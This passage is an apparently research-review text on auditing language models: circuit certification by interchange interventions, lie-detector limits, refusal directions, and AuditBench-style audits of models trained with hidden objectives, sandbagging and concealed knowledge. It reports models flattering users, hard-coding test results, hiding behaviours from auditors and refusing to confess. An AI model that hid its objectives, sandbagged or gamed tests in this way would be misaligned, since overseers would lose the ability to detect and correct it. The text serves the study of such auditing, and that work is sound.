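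Even if the 0.82 were genuine, it would not justify confidence about a particular statement, because false alarms outnumber correct ones when lies are rare. If 1% of statements are lies and a detector correctly classifies 82% of lies and 82% of honest statements, about 96% of its alarms are false. The judges in behavioural tests have the same problem. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

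### Swapping activity between inputs

Researchers use probes to look for traces of a chosen property, whereas research on circuits starts from a behaviour. The main tool in circuit research is the interchange intervention, which replaces some of the activity caused by one input with activity caused by another.

Consider the sentence "After Ana and Ben left the shop, Ben gave the bag to". A good language model continues with "Ana". If the sentence ends with "Ana gave the bag to" instead, the model continues with "Ben". Researchers run the model on the second sentence, the donor, and save the outputs of its attention heads at the last token. Then they run the model on the first sentence, but replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with the saved ones. If the model now prefers "Ben", those heads carried the answer from the donor. Repeating this with many pairs of sentences gives the set's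 success rate. Researchers might call a set sufficient if its success rate is above 90%, and the size of the smallest sufficient set is one measure of the circuit's size.

Researchers estimate the success rate from a limited number of prompts, so the estimate can be wrong. He and colleagues tested how often this leads to false conclusions in six models of the GPT-2 family. With 100 prompts, the usual method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time.

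### The price of a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues prove a general result about how many experiments such a claim requires. A mechanism, in their terms, is the rule by which a system's state produces its next state. Let m be the network's actual mechanism, and let m′ stand for any mechanism that would make the claim false. An experimenter can carry out various interventions a, and spends a share wₐ of the trials on each. The information distance D* is

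D*(m) = max_w inf_m′ Σₐ wₐ × KL(Pₘ(a) ‖ Pₘ′(a))

where Pₘ(a) is the distribution of results that mechanism m gives for intervention a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions. D* measures how much an average trial does to separate the truth from the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to tell apart from it, when the experimenter divides the trials in the best way.

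To certify a claim is to follow a procedure that asserts it wrongly with a probability of at most α. If D* is zero, any such procedure will also assert the claim with a probability of at most α when it is *true*, however many trials it uses. If D* is positive, a procedure that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. As α becomes very small, an experimenter can approach this minimum without knowing the mechanism in advance.

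Suppose a pair of heads has a true success rate of 95%, and the claim is that the rate is above 90%. The nearest falsifying mechanism succeeds exactly 90% of the time, which gives a D* of about 0.0167. With α = 0.05, the experimenter needs at least 179 trials. If the true rate were 91%, D* would be about 0.00057 and the minimum would be about 5,200 trials. Narrowing the gap from five percentage points to one requires nearly thirty times as many trials because D* shrinks roughly with the square of the gap.

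### Identical behaviour, different mechanisms

Two networks built by He and colleagues are an exact example of the case in which D* is zero. One is a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, and the other is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel in one direction only. Each has four units that are sometimes wrong. In the recurrent network the input reaches the output through all the other units, while in the chain it follows a single path. Two steps after any input, the probability of each output is exactly the same in both networks.

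They still differ in integrated information, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness. It measures how much causal structure a system loses when it is cut into parts. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of it and the chain has none. Anyone who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay gets the same data from both, so D* is zero for the claim that the network is integrated, and running more trials does not help.

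If the experimenter also records a single internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. If all four units are recorded, about four trials are enough. The theorem about models that recognise tests also involved two hypotheses with identical results, but those hypotheses disagreed about behaviour outside the test. These two networks agree on the behaviour in question and differ only in how they produce it. That difference is irrelevant to a purely behavioural disposition at this delay, but it matters if a trait such as honesty depends partly on what happens inside the network.

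However, internal access has to cover the relevant parts of a network. Recordings of three units in four-unit networks could be identical even when the networks' integrated information differed by as much as 1.13 bits. Researchers who have a language model's parameters can record everything in it, so their problem is usually knowing what to look for.

### Auditing real models

He and colleagues then applied the method to seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The models had to identify the recipient in sentences like the one about Ana and Ben, name a country's capital, or answer multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task, the researchers used a search to find small candidate sets of heads and a pilot study to estimate their success rates. Before the real test, they registered claims of the form "at most k heads suffice" and predictions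 of how many interventions each certificate would take.

The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims, against a target of 80%. The expected share of false claims among the 220 is below 5.1%. The circuit search and pilot took about 8 million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the certificates.

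Showing that no smaller set of heads would be enough takes more computation, because the researchers have to rule out every alternative. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. The researchers established the exact circuit size at the 90% threshold in six of the 16 combinations. Three models from one family named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three.

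A circuit can also change while behaviour stays the same. In one training run of the small model Pythia-160m, accuracy at identifying the recipient stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over that period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set found grew from one head to five. Further training may therefore make a certificate for one version of a model out of date, even if no behavioural test shows a difference.

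### What a certified circuit leaves open about honesty

Suppose researchers have certified that two attention heads carry the name of a country's capital. A model may use those heads whether it tells the user the right capital or retrieves the right one and then states a wrong one to agree with the user. The certification covers only the retrieval, so it doesn't establish whether the model is honest, which depends on what the rest of the network does with the result. It also applies only to the kind of prompt the researchers sampled, and they did not sample prompts in which the user expresses a strong opinion about the capital.

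Honesty is harder to study with interchange interventions than a model's recall of the name of a capital. The method requires a pair of inputs that differ in the relevant variable, and a result that counts as success. For honesty, the variable would be what the model represents as true, and the persona study shows how uncertain it is that anyone has found that variable. Proving that nothing in a network makes it lie to users would also require ruling out every mechanism that could, in contexts that nobody can list, whereas one example is enough to show that some pair of heads suffices for a behaviour.

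Refusal is the closest He and colleagues come to a safety trait. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, they certified with 120 to 200 trials that removing a single direction switches refusal off, as in the earlier experiment on published models. Refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction certified for the opposite effect made the models refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests. This is much stronger evidence about a cause than a probe reading would be, but developers can't tell from it which jailbreaks will switch refusal off through the prompt alone.

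### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Researchers can also measure whether internal tools help people find a disposition they don't know about. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks, Treutlein and other researchers did this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of reward hacking, and that three of four teams found it. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

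Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

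With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It doesn't look inside the model at all, but uses a second language model to write many varied fragments of text for the audited model to continue. The effect of tools that read or change activations depended on how the audited model had learned its behaviour:

| The model learned the behaviour from | Training against confession | Average change in success with internal tools |
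|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing it | Imitating evasive answers | About 0 |
| Documents describing it | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing it | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

The internal tools thus helped on the easiest models and slightly worsened results on the hardest, but in some cases they clearly succeeded. One model argued against regulating AI when specific laws came up. In one group of audits, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation. It found it in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

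The agent sometimes failed to use the right evidence when its tools provided it. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to misconduct they were not disposed to, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

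Newer methods have higher reported success rates, but under easier conditions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that clearly showed their hidden behaviour when triggered. The method worked on all seven, but this is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%, and the result does not cover the other six models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for unusual internal activity without specifying the behaviour in advance. Its method needs a clean reference model for comparison, which doesn't exist if the unwanted disposition arose in pretraining.

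In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also compare a fine-tuned model with its original, one unit at a time, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. They applied the same approach to models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, so a model could appear ignorant when questioned even though the information was still in its parameters.

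Finding a model that deliberately underperforms has proved especially difficult. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested one team of auditors on ten models, too few for a reliable success rate. Probes and sparse autoencoders looked promising only after the game had ended, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming. This is weak evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge.

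### Dispositions that nobody planted

All these audits concern behaviour that researchers trained into a model by narrow fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations, so dispositions that develop gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested internal tools on behaviour that had arisen by itself. Their system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, the parameter names "max" and "min" led Gemma-3-27B to misread a function in a short program. It stated that the function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed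 the parameters "a" and "b".

The researchers then showed other language models the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked them to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in words. None of the three tools made predictions better than those based on the conversation alone. The result was the same for two audited models and for predictors from three companies, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 worked overnight to find better ways of using the tools.

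The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the verbal descriptions included a claim that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not alter them, so the result isn't evidence against interchange interventions. Nobody needed the tools for these questions either, because an investigator with a particular edit in mind can make it and rerun the model. Internal evidence would be most valuable for contexts that no investigator has thought to try, and the experiment doesn't measure how well the tools work in those contexts.
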